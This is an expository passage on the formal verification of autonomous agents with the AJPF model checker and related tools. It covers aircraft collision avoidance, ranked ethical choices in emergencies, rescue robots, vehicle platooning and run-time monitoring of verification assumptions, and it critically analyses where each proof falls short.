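`sensorRange = (double) Verify.getInt(5096, 6096);`

In ordinary execution, this picks a whole number at random from 5,096 to 6,096. AJPF explores each number as a separate branch, so it checks 1,001 sensor ranges, one metre apart, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet. The group described the shorter ranges as a modelled sensor error. AJPF verified the property for all 1,001 ranges.

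The 2012 paper also gives the minimum separation at both ends of the sweep: 944 feet with the shortest range and 1,129 feet with the longest. These figures fit a simple piece of geometry. In this version of the model, the unmanned aircraft turns instantly when the intruder comes within range R, and both aircraft then fly straight until they have passed each other. Their smallest separation d is therefore proportional to R:

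d = cR

The constant c depends only on the angle of the turn and the ratio of the two speeds. Dividing 1,129 by 20,000 gives about 0.056, and so does dividing 944 by 16,719, which is 5,096 metres converted to feet. Every 1,000 feet of warning therefore adds about 56 feet of separation.

Since separation grows with sensor range, checking the shortest range would have been enough to establish the result for the other thousand. By the same proportion, the modelled aircraft would break the 500-foot rule only with a sensor range below about 8,900 feet, well below any range in the sweep. The sweep is a good demonstration that AJPF can vary a physical quantity automatically, but it provides little more information about the aircraft than one well-chosen run would have.

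### What the flight simulator gave instead

The group compared the model with the flight simulator for a sensor range of 20,000 feet. The simulated aircraft came within 820 feet of the intruder, 309 feet closer than in the model. (It also fell short of the 1,000 feet that Cameron and colleagues had intended.)

Webster and colleagues suspected the instant turns. In the model, the aircraft's heading jumped from 0 to 10.6 degrees, whereas the simulated aircraft turned gradually and so took longer to move out of the intruder's path. They measured its turn rate at 0.83 degrees a second in both turns. At that rate, a turn of 10.6 degrees takes about 13 seconds. Adding the turn rate to the model removed most of the discrepancy:

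| Source | Minimum separation | Excess over the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | none |
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Model with gradual turns | 929 feet | 109 feet |

They thought the remaining 109 feet might be due to roll. An aircraft takes time to bank before it turns, which the simulator included but the model left out because of project constraints. Using the model with gradual turns, AJPF then verified the 500-foot property again for the whole range of sensor settings.

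Finding the discrepancy is probably this study's most useful result. AJPF had already verified the property in a model that overstated separation by more than a third. Its output could not have revealed the mistake, so finding it required a comparison with something outside the checker.

The comparison is weaker as evidence that the corrected model is accurate, because the group took the model's headings, timing and turn rate from the same simulated scenario they compared it with. A model adjusted in this way ought to come close to the simulation's result. A harder test would be to predict the separation in an encounter not used to build the model, such as one with a faster intruder or a larger turn.

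Both versions of the model also made the aircraft look safer than it was in the simulator. At a range of 20,000 feet this does not affect the verdict, since 820 feet is well above the 500-foot limit. At the shortest range in the sweep, the simulator would probably have given about 635 feet, if the original error of 309 feet stayed the same. The error should stay the same provided the aircraft makes the same turn and finishes it before the intruder passes. The verified result therefore looks right for this encounter, although the margin is much smaller than the first model's 944 feet suggests.

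With a shorter sensor range, the remaining error could change the verification result. On the same assumptions, the corrected model would keep to the rule down to a range of about 12,400 feet, while the simulated aircraft would break it below about 14,300 feet. At ranges between these two, AJPF would verify an aircraft that comes within 500 feet of the intruder in the simulator. A developer could guard against this by adding a margin to the definition of `separationUnsafe`, so that the belief appears at, say, 650 feet.

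In 2011, Cameron and colleagues had not yet added wind to the simulator, and its central hub gave their avoidance function the exact position and heading of every other aircraft. A real aircraft would get this information intermittently and with measurement errors, from radar, air traffic control or its own cameras. Cameron and colleagues warned that the encounter could have many different outcomes once the simulation included such errors, and that inaccurate information could lead the Executive to a catastrophic decision.

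The sensor-range sweep covers only late-detection errors. The modelled sensor always detects the intruder eventually and never loses it during the turn. The group studied missed detections separately in PRISM. In one check, Cameron and colleagues gave the sensor an error rate of 0.01% and found that the aircraft followed the head-on rule 99.98% of the time. That rule concerns the direction of the turn, so the PRISM result doesn't give the probability that the aircraft will stay 500 feet away.

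### Detail at the expense of coverage

Webster and colleagues argued in 2014 that a more realistic environment can make a proof less reliable. Suppose the agent's only input is whether an aircraft is approaching head-on, yes or no. A checker that tries both values explores every decision the agent can make. Adding positions and speeds to the environment cannot give the agent any new decisions, because it still receives only yes or no, but it can remove some. If no aircraft in the detailed model ever approaches head-on, the answer is always no, and the checker never reaches the plans for responding to an intruder.

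The 500-foot model similarly loses coverage because it contains only one intruder, which always arrives from straight ahead. AJPF therefore never explores what the agent does if a second aircraft appears during the turn. Webster and colleagues said the Executive can deal with intruders from other directions because it responds to all of them in the same way. That may be true of the Executive's decision, but the geometry of the encounter affects whether the Planner's route keeps the aircraft 500 feet from the intruder, and they checked only the head-on case.

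They recommended using several environment models, with simple ones to cover all the agent's decisions and detailed ones to test numerical requirements. This is sensible, but the results do not automatically combine into a proof for the whole aircraft. The alert model shows that the full Executive eventually starts to avoid an intruder. The flight model shows that a smaller agent stays far enough away if it starts at one of the tested ranges. Combining these results would require showing that the full Executive starts early enough, which "eventually" does not guarantee. Every 1,000 feet that the aircraft close before the turn begins reduces their minimum separation by about 56 feet, just as a shorter sensor range does.

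Webster and colleagues also suggested varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, and accepted that this would take longer. Checking 100 values of each with the existing 1,001 sensor ranges would mean just over a billion combinations, which would take nearly 32 years at one second each. A developer could use larger steps, but would then need a reason to believe that nothing goes wrong between the values it checked. The proportional relationship provides such a reason for sensor range in a head-on encounter with instant turns. There may be no equally simple relationship for an intruder that crosses the aircraft's path at an angle or changes course.

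Another approach is to reason about all the positions at once. Webster and colleagues cited work from 2009 in which André Platzer and Edmund Clarke used a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs. They studied a manoeuvre in which two aircraft avoid each other by flying around an imaginary roundabout. Their proof covered every case in their mathematical model without stepping through distances a metre at a time. However, it relied on both aircraft cooperating, which the intruder in the 500-foot study did not do. It also covered only the manoeuvre, so a developer would still have to check that the agent's program begins it when it should.

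## Choosing which rule to break in an emergency

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. Whichever way the unmanned aircraft goes, it risks hitting something, so no agent could pass a check that it always follows the rules.

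In 2011, Webster and colleagues handled one awkward case by writing an exception that let the agent turn left to match another aircraft's signal. Programmers cannot write an exception for every emergency because they cannot foresee them all. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), proposed a more general method. The agent is given a ranked list of harms and rule violations to avoid, and it chooses the plan with the least serious violations.

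### When the ordinary plans run out

They wrote the agent in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. They assumed that its ordinary plans were ethical and that someone had already verified them against the Rules of the Air. The ranking matters only when the agent has no ordinary plan for its goal, or has tried one without success. It then works like this:

1. The agent rules out any plan it has already tried for the current goal.
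2. If no plan is left, it asks an external planner for new ones. It sends the planner its goal and a list of concerns, such as "do not collide with people".
3. The planner returns several plans, each annotated with the concerns it might violate.
4. The agent carries out the plan with the least serious violations. If that fails, it tries the next best.

For each emergency, the group hard-coded a substitute that returned a fixed set of plans, rather than building a general planner. They considered also sending the planner the agent's ranking and letting the planner choose, but they wanted the agent to keep its ranking private. Leaving the choice to the agent also lets AJPF check that choice.

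*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an earlier design by Arkin and colleagues for autonomous weapons, in which a separate "ethical governor" vetoes any use of lethal force that breaks a constraint. A weapon has the option of not firing, but vetoing every plan would not help an aircraft that is running out of fuel, because it has to come down somewhere.

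### Principles, policies and ranks

The group extended the work in a 2016 article, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate its two main definitions. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. The logical formula φ might stand for "nobody comes to harm". An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is an order that ranks any two of them, with ties allowed. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂. Every policy also contains a dummy principle that nothing can violate, so that a harmless plan ranks above all others.

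Principles this general do not tell an agent what to avoid at a given moment. Moving ten metres to the left could hurt someone if the aircraft is on the ground but may be harmless in the air. The 2013 agent therefore stores concrete concerns in the form E(c, φ, i), where c is a context such as a flight phase, φ is the concern and i is its rank. A higher number means a more serious violation. For the brake failure, damage to the aircraft itself has rank 1, a collision with airport hardware 2, a collision with people 3 and a collision with a manned aircraft 4. The planner returns three plans:

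| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, people | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left, because the worst thing it risks there is breaking some lights.

When plans violate several concerns, the agent compares them rank by rank, starting with the most serious. It prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the plans tie, it moves to the next rank, and so on. Plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical.

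This comparison is itself an ethical position. One violation at a high rank outweighs any number of violations at lower ranks. Dennis and colleagues also ignored the degree of a violation, so a plan that endangers one person scores the same as one that endangers twenty. Probability does not count either, so a slight chance of hitting a person outweighs the near-certain loss of the aircraft.

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a later set of slides by Dennis, summarises the tie-breaking rule differently, so that if the worst concerns are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse. Suppose one plan violates a concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while another violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 2. The aircraft would choose the first plan under the 2013 rule and the second under the version on the slides. The slides may just be shortening the original rule, but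 a regulator would need to know which version the aircraft used.

### An intruder that keeps matching the turn

A second emergency requires the tie-break. Breaking the rule to turn right and breaking the 500-foot rule both rank 2, colliding with something on the ground ranks 3, and colliding with an aircraft ranks 4.

1. The aircraft is cruising when its sensor reports an intruder head-on. The agent follows its ordinary plan, turns right and waits to see whether this works.
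2. The intruder is still approaching. The agent has used its only ordinary plan, so it asks the planner for more.
3. The planner returns three: turn left (a violation of rank 2), make an emergency landing (ranks 2, 3 and 4) or return to base (rank 4).
4. The agent turns left, but the intruder changes course to match.
5. The two remaining plans both risk a collision with an aircraft, so they are level at rank 4. The emergency landing also risks hitting something on the ground, at rank 3. The agent therefore returns to base, and this time it avoids the intruder.

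Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check this agent. They wrote one formula for each concern. If φ₃ is the concern about objects on the ground and φ₄ the one about other aircraft, the formula for φ₃ is:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Whenever the agent selects a plan that violates φ₃, every plan it has not yet tried must violate φ₃ or φ₄. The other three formulas follow the same pattern, each listing the concerns at least as serious as the one violated. AJPF explored every case in which a plan might succeed or fail and the intruder might appear or disappear. It verified each formula in 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

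That is much faster than the two hours AJPF took to check the Executive's fuel property, but this agent handled only one kind of encounter. The group did not determine how well the method would scale.

The four formulas do not test the tie-break. If the agent had wrongly chosen the emergency landing at step 5, all four would still hold, because the only other untried plan, returning to base, violates φ₄, which is as serious as anything the landing violates. Dennis and colleagues wrote that similar properties could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they did not print any.

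They were also unhappy with how they had changed the agent to make the check possible. AJPF's property language cannot refer to ethical concerns or untried plans, so they made the agent store this information as beliefs and gave it extra rules for reasoning about them. These additions could affect the program's behavior, so a manufacturer would have to leave them in the aircraft's software or show that removing them does not affect its behavior.

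### Varying the plans instead of the intruder

According to Dennis, the aircraft work used two other kinds of search. In one, the plans had no names or details, and AJPF tried every combination of concerns they might violate. This search is the most general of the three because its result does not depend on a particular emergency.

In the other, the plans and their consequences stayed the same, but AJPF varied which plans were available. In the 2013 version, an aircraft with a low-fuel warning could land in a field with overhead power lines, in a field with people in it or on an empty public road. The agent chose the road. Endangering people had the highest rank, 5. Landing on the road or near the power lines would endanger critical infrastructure, which had rank 4, but landing near the power lines also risked hitting objects on the ground.

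The version in Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper adds the option of landing in an empty field, which violates none of the principles. Each of four plans can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and the group checked that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was not available. This version uses a shorter list of principles, and choosing either the road or the power lines violates only "do not damage property". The ranking therefore no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer the road to the power lines. Wording the principles more broadly leaves more choices that the ranking does not settle.

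### If the annotations are wrong

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) claimed that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's annotations. If the planner overlooks a person in a field, the agent may land there without violating any of the properties.

Even the hand-written annotations from 2013 have gaps. The brake-failure scenario has lights on both sides of the runway, but the annotation for turning right leaves them out. This makes no difference, because the person on that side matters more than the lights. In the intruder scenario, the annotation for turning left mentions only the rule about turning right and omits the risk of a collision, which remains because the intruder follows. If the planner had included that risk, the left turn would have had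 violations of ranks 4 and 2, and the agent would have returned to base first. AJPF would have verified the agent with either annotation.

Dennis and Fisher acknowledged the general problem in 2018, observing that case studies in this field either gather evidence in very simple ways or have an oracle supply it. They proposed a separate component to assess each kind of concern, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" to weigh the results. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by model checking and test the accuracy of the other components by other means. Simulation might predict collisions, but they doubted that it could reveal a threat to someone's free will. Most of the concerns for an aircraft are physical, so the annotations should be easier to test than in a care home, but engineers would still have to test them for a real planner, which the aircraft studies did not have.

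### If the ranking is wrong

The printed code for the brake failure numbers the ranks backwards, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for a collision with a manned aircraft. Under the comparison rule in the text, an agent with this policy would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. But if a developer made the same mistake in a real policy and wrote the formulas from the same list, AJPF would verify the agent even though it made the worst choice.

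Dennis and colleagues wrote that their agent was autonomous in its choice of actions but not in its choice of concerns and policy, which people construct. They developed the emergency scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, and offered their general list of concerns only as an example.

They also assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. These assumptions limit how unforeseen the circumstances can be. If an aircraft low on fuel also meets an intruder, two policies apply at once, and there may be no rule for comparing a concern from one with a concern from the other. The group left such cases to future work.

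In 2024, Dennis and Fisher addressed more fully whether the rules are right by separating checks that a program follows its ethical rules from checks that the rules produce acceptable decisions in particular scenarios. The low-fuel check is the second kind. People who cannot agree on how to rank property against animals may still agree that an aircraft should not land on a road when there is an empty field. The method is sensible, but it can expose a bad ranking only in scenarios that somebody thinks to check.

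Dennis and Fisher argued that such checks are necessary even if everyone affected has approved the rules. Their example is a smart home that they had programmed with the principle of double effect, which permits some actions with harmful side effects but forbids using a harm to achieve a good end. The house was on fire at night, and people needed the lights to see their way out. The program gave 10 points for people being safe and took away 1 for having the lights on, because that uses resources. It therefore classed the lights as a harm used to achieve a good end and ruled out the evacuation. The developers had not expected this, and at first they could not agree on how to fix it. A ranked list is simpler than this principle, but few people asked to approve one would work through all its consequences.

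### Who should set the ranking

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, wrote that a machine has to meet the ethical requirements of its designers, its users and regulators. The law may also limit what any of them can choose. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, noted that drivers in Germany could not legally exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, because saving one person does not justify endangering another. A policy that always ranks a traffic rule below human life could therefore be unlawful in some places. The paper proposes certifying autonomous systems in three layers but leaves to others the question of what makes a decision good.

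Marija Slavkovik, who co-wrote the aircraft study, later worked on combining the views of several groups. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a hypothetical smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The parents want the house to tell them and not the police, the law requires it to tell the police, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law forbids this. The method treats these positions as arguments that attack or support one another. It finds the sets of arguments that can be accepted together and selects the set that serves the most important values. When legality is ranked first, one way of comparing the sets leads the house to call the police, while another allows either outcome.

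This gives each party a say, but someone still has to rank the values and choose the method of comparison. Liao and colleagues assumed that the ranking was given. Menon, Carta and Foerster, in *EETAS*, described a structured game in which stakeholders discuss which ethical trade-offs they would accept from a proposed system, and the results could inform a ranking. For an aircraft, though, the stakeholders include anyone who might be underneath it, and Dennis still listed identifying stakeholders as an open question.

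## From what the agent believes to what happens: rescue robots and vehicle platoons

An agent that ranks its emergency plans by a planner's annotations can pass every check even if the annotations are wrong. The Liverpool group accepted this deliberately. They aimed to verify an agent's choices against its own beliefs, and left the outcomes of those choices to other kinds of evidence.

### Finite choices, endless effects

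In their paper on decision-making, Dennis and colleagues apply this by replacing □¬bad with □B¬bad. They also replace ◇good with ◇B good in requirements for progress.

Their main reason was that an agent has a finite number of choices. A checker can try all three options open to a cruise control agent, which are to accelerate, brake or hold its speed, but it can't try every position and speed that might follow, because these vary continuously.

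Engineers can analyse continuous motion with a hybrid automaton, a diagram of discrete states in which each state has its own differential equations. A checker calculates the whole range of positions and speeds the system can reach in one state before it moves to the next. Dennis and colleagues objected that this range depends on the system's values when it enters the state, which makes it hard to check the decisions separately from the physics. They also wanted evidence about the program that would actually run, whereas a hybrid automaton is a model of the system.

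They also distrusted guarantees about outcomes, because these depend on assumptions about the world that even the modellers may lose track of.

In a keynote talk, Dennis gave a small example of an error that checking a robot's choices can find. The robot has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. The checker tries all four combinations of these beliefs. If the programmer has not specified which rule takes priority, a robot that believes there is both an obstacle and a path may drive on. Dennis described such wrong priorities as typical of the errors the method detects. The checker can find them without a model of the robot's motors or surroundings.

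### A search of nine squares

Dennis and colleagues still wanted to draw conclusions about the world, and they used a simulated search-and-rescue robot to show how. The robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. It visits unchecked squares until it sees the person or has ruled out the whole area.

For the check, the environment class told the robot at random that it did or did not see a human. AJPF verified that if the robot, s, never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been on every square:

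□¬B(s, human) → ◇B(s, at(x, y)) for each of the nine squares (x, y)

This covers only the robot's beliefs. To show that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- **Sensing:** the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is on the same square as the human.
- **Movement:** the robot believes it is on a square exactly when it is there.
- **The person:** the human stays on one square.

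The proof then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the robot at some point believes it sees a human. By the sensing assumption, it is on the human's square, so it has found the person.
2. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the property AJPF verified, it eventually believes it is on each square, including the human's.
3. By the movement assumption, it really is on the human's square at that moment.
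4. By the sensing assumption, it must then believe it sees a human, which contradicts step 2. So only the first case is possible.

The Logics Workbench, an automatic theorem prover, confirmed the argument for the nine-square grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because a person who can crawl might move onto a square the robot has already ruled out.

The movement assumption is false for the printed program, even if the motors work perfectly. The robot adds `at(X,Y)` to its beliefs before it issues the command to move there, so it briefly believes it is on a square it has not reached. Taken literally, the theorem therefore does not apply to this robot. It would probably be enough to assume instead that the robot arrives on each square before it uses its sensor to rule that square out. Because the assumption is written as a formula, a reader can find the problem by comparing it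 with the program.

Dennis and colleagues added a second robot that lifts rubble. They verified that the searcher sends the lifter a message whenever it finds someone, and that the lifter eventually believes the person is free after it receives such a message. If every message arrives, together these results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. Checking the robots separately keeps each model-checking search small.

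In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The sensors may never report this, so the group could not prove that the lifter eventually believes the person is free. Instead, they proved that once the lifter believes a person is trapped at some position, it eventually either intends to free the person or believes it has done so.

### Borrowing a proof about collisions

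For a car, working out what happens from what the agent believes requires some physics. Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars with a certain kind of cruise control never collide. Under their rule, a moving car may choose any acceleration or braking within its limits if the gap to the car in front is safe. Otherwise, it must brake with at least a fixed minimum force.

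Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent for such a car and gave it goals that the mathematical version lacked, such as reaching the speed limit. A second version followed the British Highway Code's rules on overtaking. For the first agent, AJPF verified that the car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe:

□(A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

They concluded that the agent obeys the constraints in the earlier proof, provided that something else calculates `safe` correctly.

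However, the formula covers only part of the rule. A car that holds its speed when the gap becomes unsafe satisfies the formula because it doesn't accelerate, but it breaks the rule and may hit the car in front. The printed agent has a plan to brake when it stops believing that the gap is safe. To rely on the collision proof, an engineer would also have to verify this plan and show that the car starts braking within the reaction time the proof allows, but AJPF cannot measure reaction time.

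### A platoon checked with two tools

The group's study of vehicle platoons used a second model checker for timing. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically at close range. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, gave each vehicle a Gwendolen agent to decide when to join or leave. A vehicle that wants to join in front of vehicle X does so as follows:

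1. It asks the leader for the place.
2. The leader tells X to drop back until the gap in front of it has grown from about 5 metres to about 17.
3. The leader sends the joining vehicle an agreement.
4. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
5. The agent switches on automatic speed control and, once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one in front, automatic steering.
6. The vehicle reports that it has joined, and the leader tells X to close the gap.

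One requirement is that a vehicle must not start to change lane before it has the leader's agreement. Kamali and colleagues wrote this in two ways. In simplified notation, with W for "unless", the stronger formula for follower f3 is:

□(G(f3, join) → (¬A(f3, changeLane) W B(f3, agreement)))

The weaker one is:

□(G(f3, join) ∧ ¬B(f3, agreement)) → □¬A(f3, changeLane)

The weaker formula applies only if the agreement never arrives. A vehicle that pulled across one second before receiving the agreement would still satisfy it. Kamali and colleagues called the weaker formula an instance of the stronger one and, for brevity, printed their other safety properties only in the weaker form. An assessor would need to ask which form AJPF had checked.

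AJPF took around 12 hours, even though it ran only one vehicle's agent and supplied everything else as messages and percepts. Checking the whole platoon this way was not feasible. For that, the group built a model by hand for Uppaal, a checker for timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks:

| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | the agent's own program | hand-built automata |
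| Vehicles | one | a leader and three followers |
| Timing | order of events only | seconds |
| Running time | around 12 hours | under 3 seconds |

Uppaal verified that a vehicle receives an agreement only after the vehicle behind the new place has made room. AJPF covers the requirement that an agent does not start a lane change without an agreement. If AJPF checked the stronger formula, the two results together mean that no agent starts a lane change before there is a gap. But the driver steers during the lane change, so the proof does not rule out the driver pulling across early.

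Kamali and colleagues also proved a general theorem for joining such results. For two vehicles, the complete system is:

S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂

Each V is a vehicle, each A is its agent, Comms is the radio link, and ∥ means that the parts run side by side. The theorem requires three checks. In the first two, AJPF checks the requirements on each agent, using versions of the vehicle and the radio link without clocks. In these versions, "a message arrives within three seconds" becomes "a message eventually arrives". They allow everything the timed versions allow and more, so a proof that uses them also holds for the timed system. In the third, Uppaal checks the timing requirements on the whole system, with each agent replaced by a simplified one that has no beliefs. If all three succeed, S meets both sets of requirements.

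This works only if no requirement mixes belief with time, as in "the vehicle believes within five seconds that it has joined". The method also treats the agents' reasoning as instantaneous. The hardest condition to establish is that each simplified agent sends and receives the same messages as the real one. Kamali and colleagues built the simplified agents by hand, wrote formulas describing their behaviour, and used AJPF to verify those formulas on the real program. This would reveal a mismatch in any behaviour the formulas cover, but it does not prove that the two agents are equivalent. The group planned to generate the automata directly from the program.

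The timing figures are also inconsistent. The paper allows 10 ± 5 seconds for opening or closing a gap, the same for approaching the vehicle in front, and 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lane. Joining a platoon involves opening a gap, changing lane, approaching and closing the gap, so it should take between 30 and 70 seconds. The property for Uppaal requires between 50 and 90. This range, and the corresponding one for leaving, would be right if opening or closing a gap took 20 ± 5 seconds. One of the printed figures is probably wrong, and the timing proof is useful only if the model contained the right one.

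The most serious omission is that the verified program depends on the radio link but has no plans for dealing with its failure. Assuming that "a message eventually arrives" still means assuming that no message is lost. The group had wanted the agent to cope with communication delays and to dissolve the platoon if they persisted, but when they added these two procedures, AJPF could not verify any property.

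Later studies combined more methods. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about the road space each vehicle needs. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a simulated Mars rover whose developers checked the agent in AJPF, its interface with the environment in the program verifier Dafny, and the communication with its arm, mast and wheels in the checker FDR4. They also used the models from these checks to decide which assumptions to monitor while the rover was running. Each extra tool covers something the others miss, but engineers then have to show that another pair of models agree.

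### Watching for a broken assumption

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) calls an assumption "sufficient" for a property if verification succeeds under it. A sufficient assumption can still be false in operation. A run-time monitor is a program that watches the running system and reports when an assumption is false.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) tried this on a cruise control agent with four yes-or-no percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. They checked that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, at every later moment it is either braking or will eventually believe it is safe again. This property covers part of the duty to brake, which the earlier cruise control property left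 out, but it sets no deadline.

Four percepts give 16 combinations. Ferrando and colleagues then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which leaves 10:

| Environment for the check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, written by hand | 949 | 18 min 55 s |
| All combinations, generated automatically | 949 | 20 min 4 s |
| With the two assumptions | 355 | 4 min 45 s |

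The assumptions saved about three-quarters of the time, but they also made it possible to verify a dangerous agent:

1. The group changed the agent so that it never overrode the driver, since many people think an autonomous car should not.
2. With all 16 combinations, the property was false, because a driver could keep accelerating in an unsafe situation and the car would never brake.
3. With the two assumptions, the property was true.
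4. In a simple motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could make the car crash.
5. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration and identified the broken assumption.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, made such assumptions easier to write. The one about acceleration takes a single line:

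`when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`

A compiler turns this line into a trace expression, which describes the permitted sequences of events. The tools then generate both the Java environment for AJPF and the monitor from that expression, so a developer can't change an assumption in the proof and forget to change it in the monitor. This depends on both translations being correct, and in 2018 the group had yet to show that the generated environments match their trace expressions. The monitor needs little computation, because the time it takes to process each new event does not grow as the record gets longer.

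The assumption about acceleration is too strict to hold in ordinary driving. Suppose the driver is accelerating safely when the car in front brakes hard. The agent loses the belief `safe` while it still believes `driver_accelerates`, and the monitor reports a violation before the driver has time to react. AJPF's proof therefore doesn't cover one of the situations in which braking matters most. Running the monitor during testing should reveal the problem quickly, and the developer could then revise the assumption and repeat the check.

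After deployment, a report is useful only if something can act on it. Ferrando and colleagues suggested handing control to a person or to a fail-safe system. An unmanned aircraft that has lost its radio link can't hand control to a person, so it would need a simpler fallback, which someone would also have to verify.

### An agent that is wrong about everything

Suppose a person is trapped under the rubble and dust covers the rescue robot's camera. The robot visits all nine squares, sees nobody, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. It has still satisfied every property AJPF verified. Dennis and colleagues wrote that their guarantees are about a system's decisions, "not about its external effects".

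A monitor like the one Ferrando and colleagues built would not help this robot, because it receives the agent's beliefs and actions, and here they are consistent. In the motorway example, the monitor caught the driver because two of the car's beliefs conflicted with an assumption. If the car had wrongly believed that the gap was safe, the monitor would have found no conflict. To detect such a false belief, a monitor needs another source of information, such as a second sensor.

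Even a belief calculated from accurate measurements can be false. The cruise control agent believes `safe` if the gap satisfies a formula taken from the collision proof, which Dennis and colleagues print as:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x is position and v is speed, with f for the following car and l for the one in front. A is the greatest acceleration, B the hardest possible braking, b the minimum braking and ε the reaction time. The left side should be the furthest point where the following car might stop, and the right side the nearest point where the car in front might stop.

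The left side comes from the case where the following car accelerates at A for the whole reaction time and then brakes at b. The car covers εv_f + Aε²/2 before it brakes, and starts braking at a speed of v_f + Aε. Adding the stopping distance from that speed gives the printed expression, except that the last bracket should be (Aε²/2 + εv_f). The printed formula omits the distance the car covers at its existing speed before it brakes, which is at least 15 metres at 30 metres a second with a reaction time of half a second.

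The group may have left out the term when copying the formula into the paper. But if the car's software had the same error, AJPF would still verify that the car accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. An engineer would have to find the error by checking the formula itself, as Loos and colleagues checked their own version with KeYmaera.

Evidence about a physical sensor is usually an error rate, which does not fit an assumption that the robot sees a human "exactly when" one is there. Suppose the rescue robot's sensor is right on each square 98% of the time, independently of the other squares, and the robot stops at its first sighting. If the person is on the last square it visits, the robot stops in the right place only if all nine readings are right, and the chance of that is 0.98⁹, or about 83%.

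Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove theorems that take such error rates into account. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fisher said that the group could do either agent verification or probabilistic verification and was developing ways to combine them. For ordinary sensors, separate sensor evidence answers the objection well if there is a measured error rate and a calculation of this kind. Without the calculation, a regulator has a proof about decisions and an error rate for the sensor, but doesn't know how often the whole system fails.

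### Beliefs from learned classifiers

Ferrando and colleagues noted in 2021 that a BDI agent's percepts may come from image classifiers trained by machine learning. This makes little difference to AJPF, because each output reaches the agent as a fact that is either present or absent. A check that tries every combination of these facts includes the cases in which the classifier is wrong, and it can still show that the agent stops whenever the classifier reports an obstacle.

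The sensing assumption becomes harder to support. No formula defines which images contain a person, so engineers have to estimate the classifier's accuracy from a sample of images. The estimate may not hold in smoke or unfamiliar light. Errors may also occur in consecutive frames, because a classifier that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, nearly identical frame. Calculations that treat each reading as independent, like the one for the nine squares, would then be wrong.

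*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a method for deriving assumptions about a neural network rather than guessing them. Given a model of the rest of the system and a safety property, an algorithm computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that makes the property hold, meaning the one that rules out no more behaviour than necessary. A monitor then checks the network's outputs against this assumption while the system runs. This check does not require the correct output for comparison, but its guarantee depends on the model of the rest of the system.

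This approach is promising for tasks such as steering, where a bad sequence of outputs may look wrong in itself. It would help less with the rescue robot. If the classifier reports nobody on any of the nine squares, a monitor that receives only those reports cannot distinguish an empty building from one where the classifier missed someone.

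## State-space limits and attempts to overcome them

A check that tries every combination of percepts does not depend on how accurate the sensors or classifiers are, but the number of cases grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no percepts have 1,024 combinations, any of which can arise in each reasoning cycle, so two cycles allow more than a million sequences.

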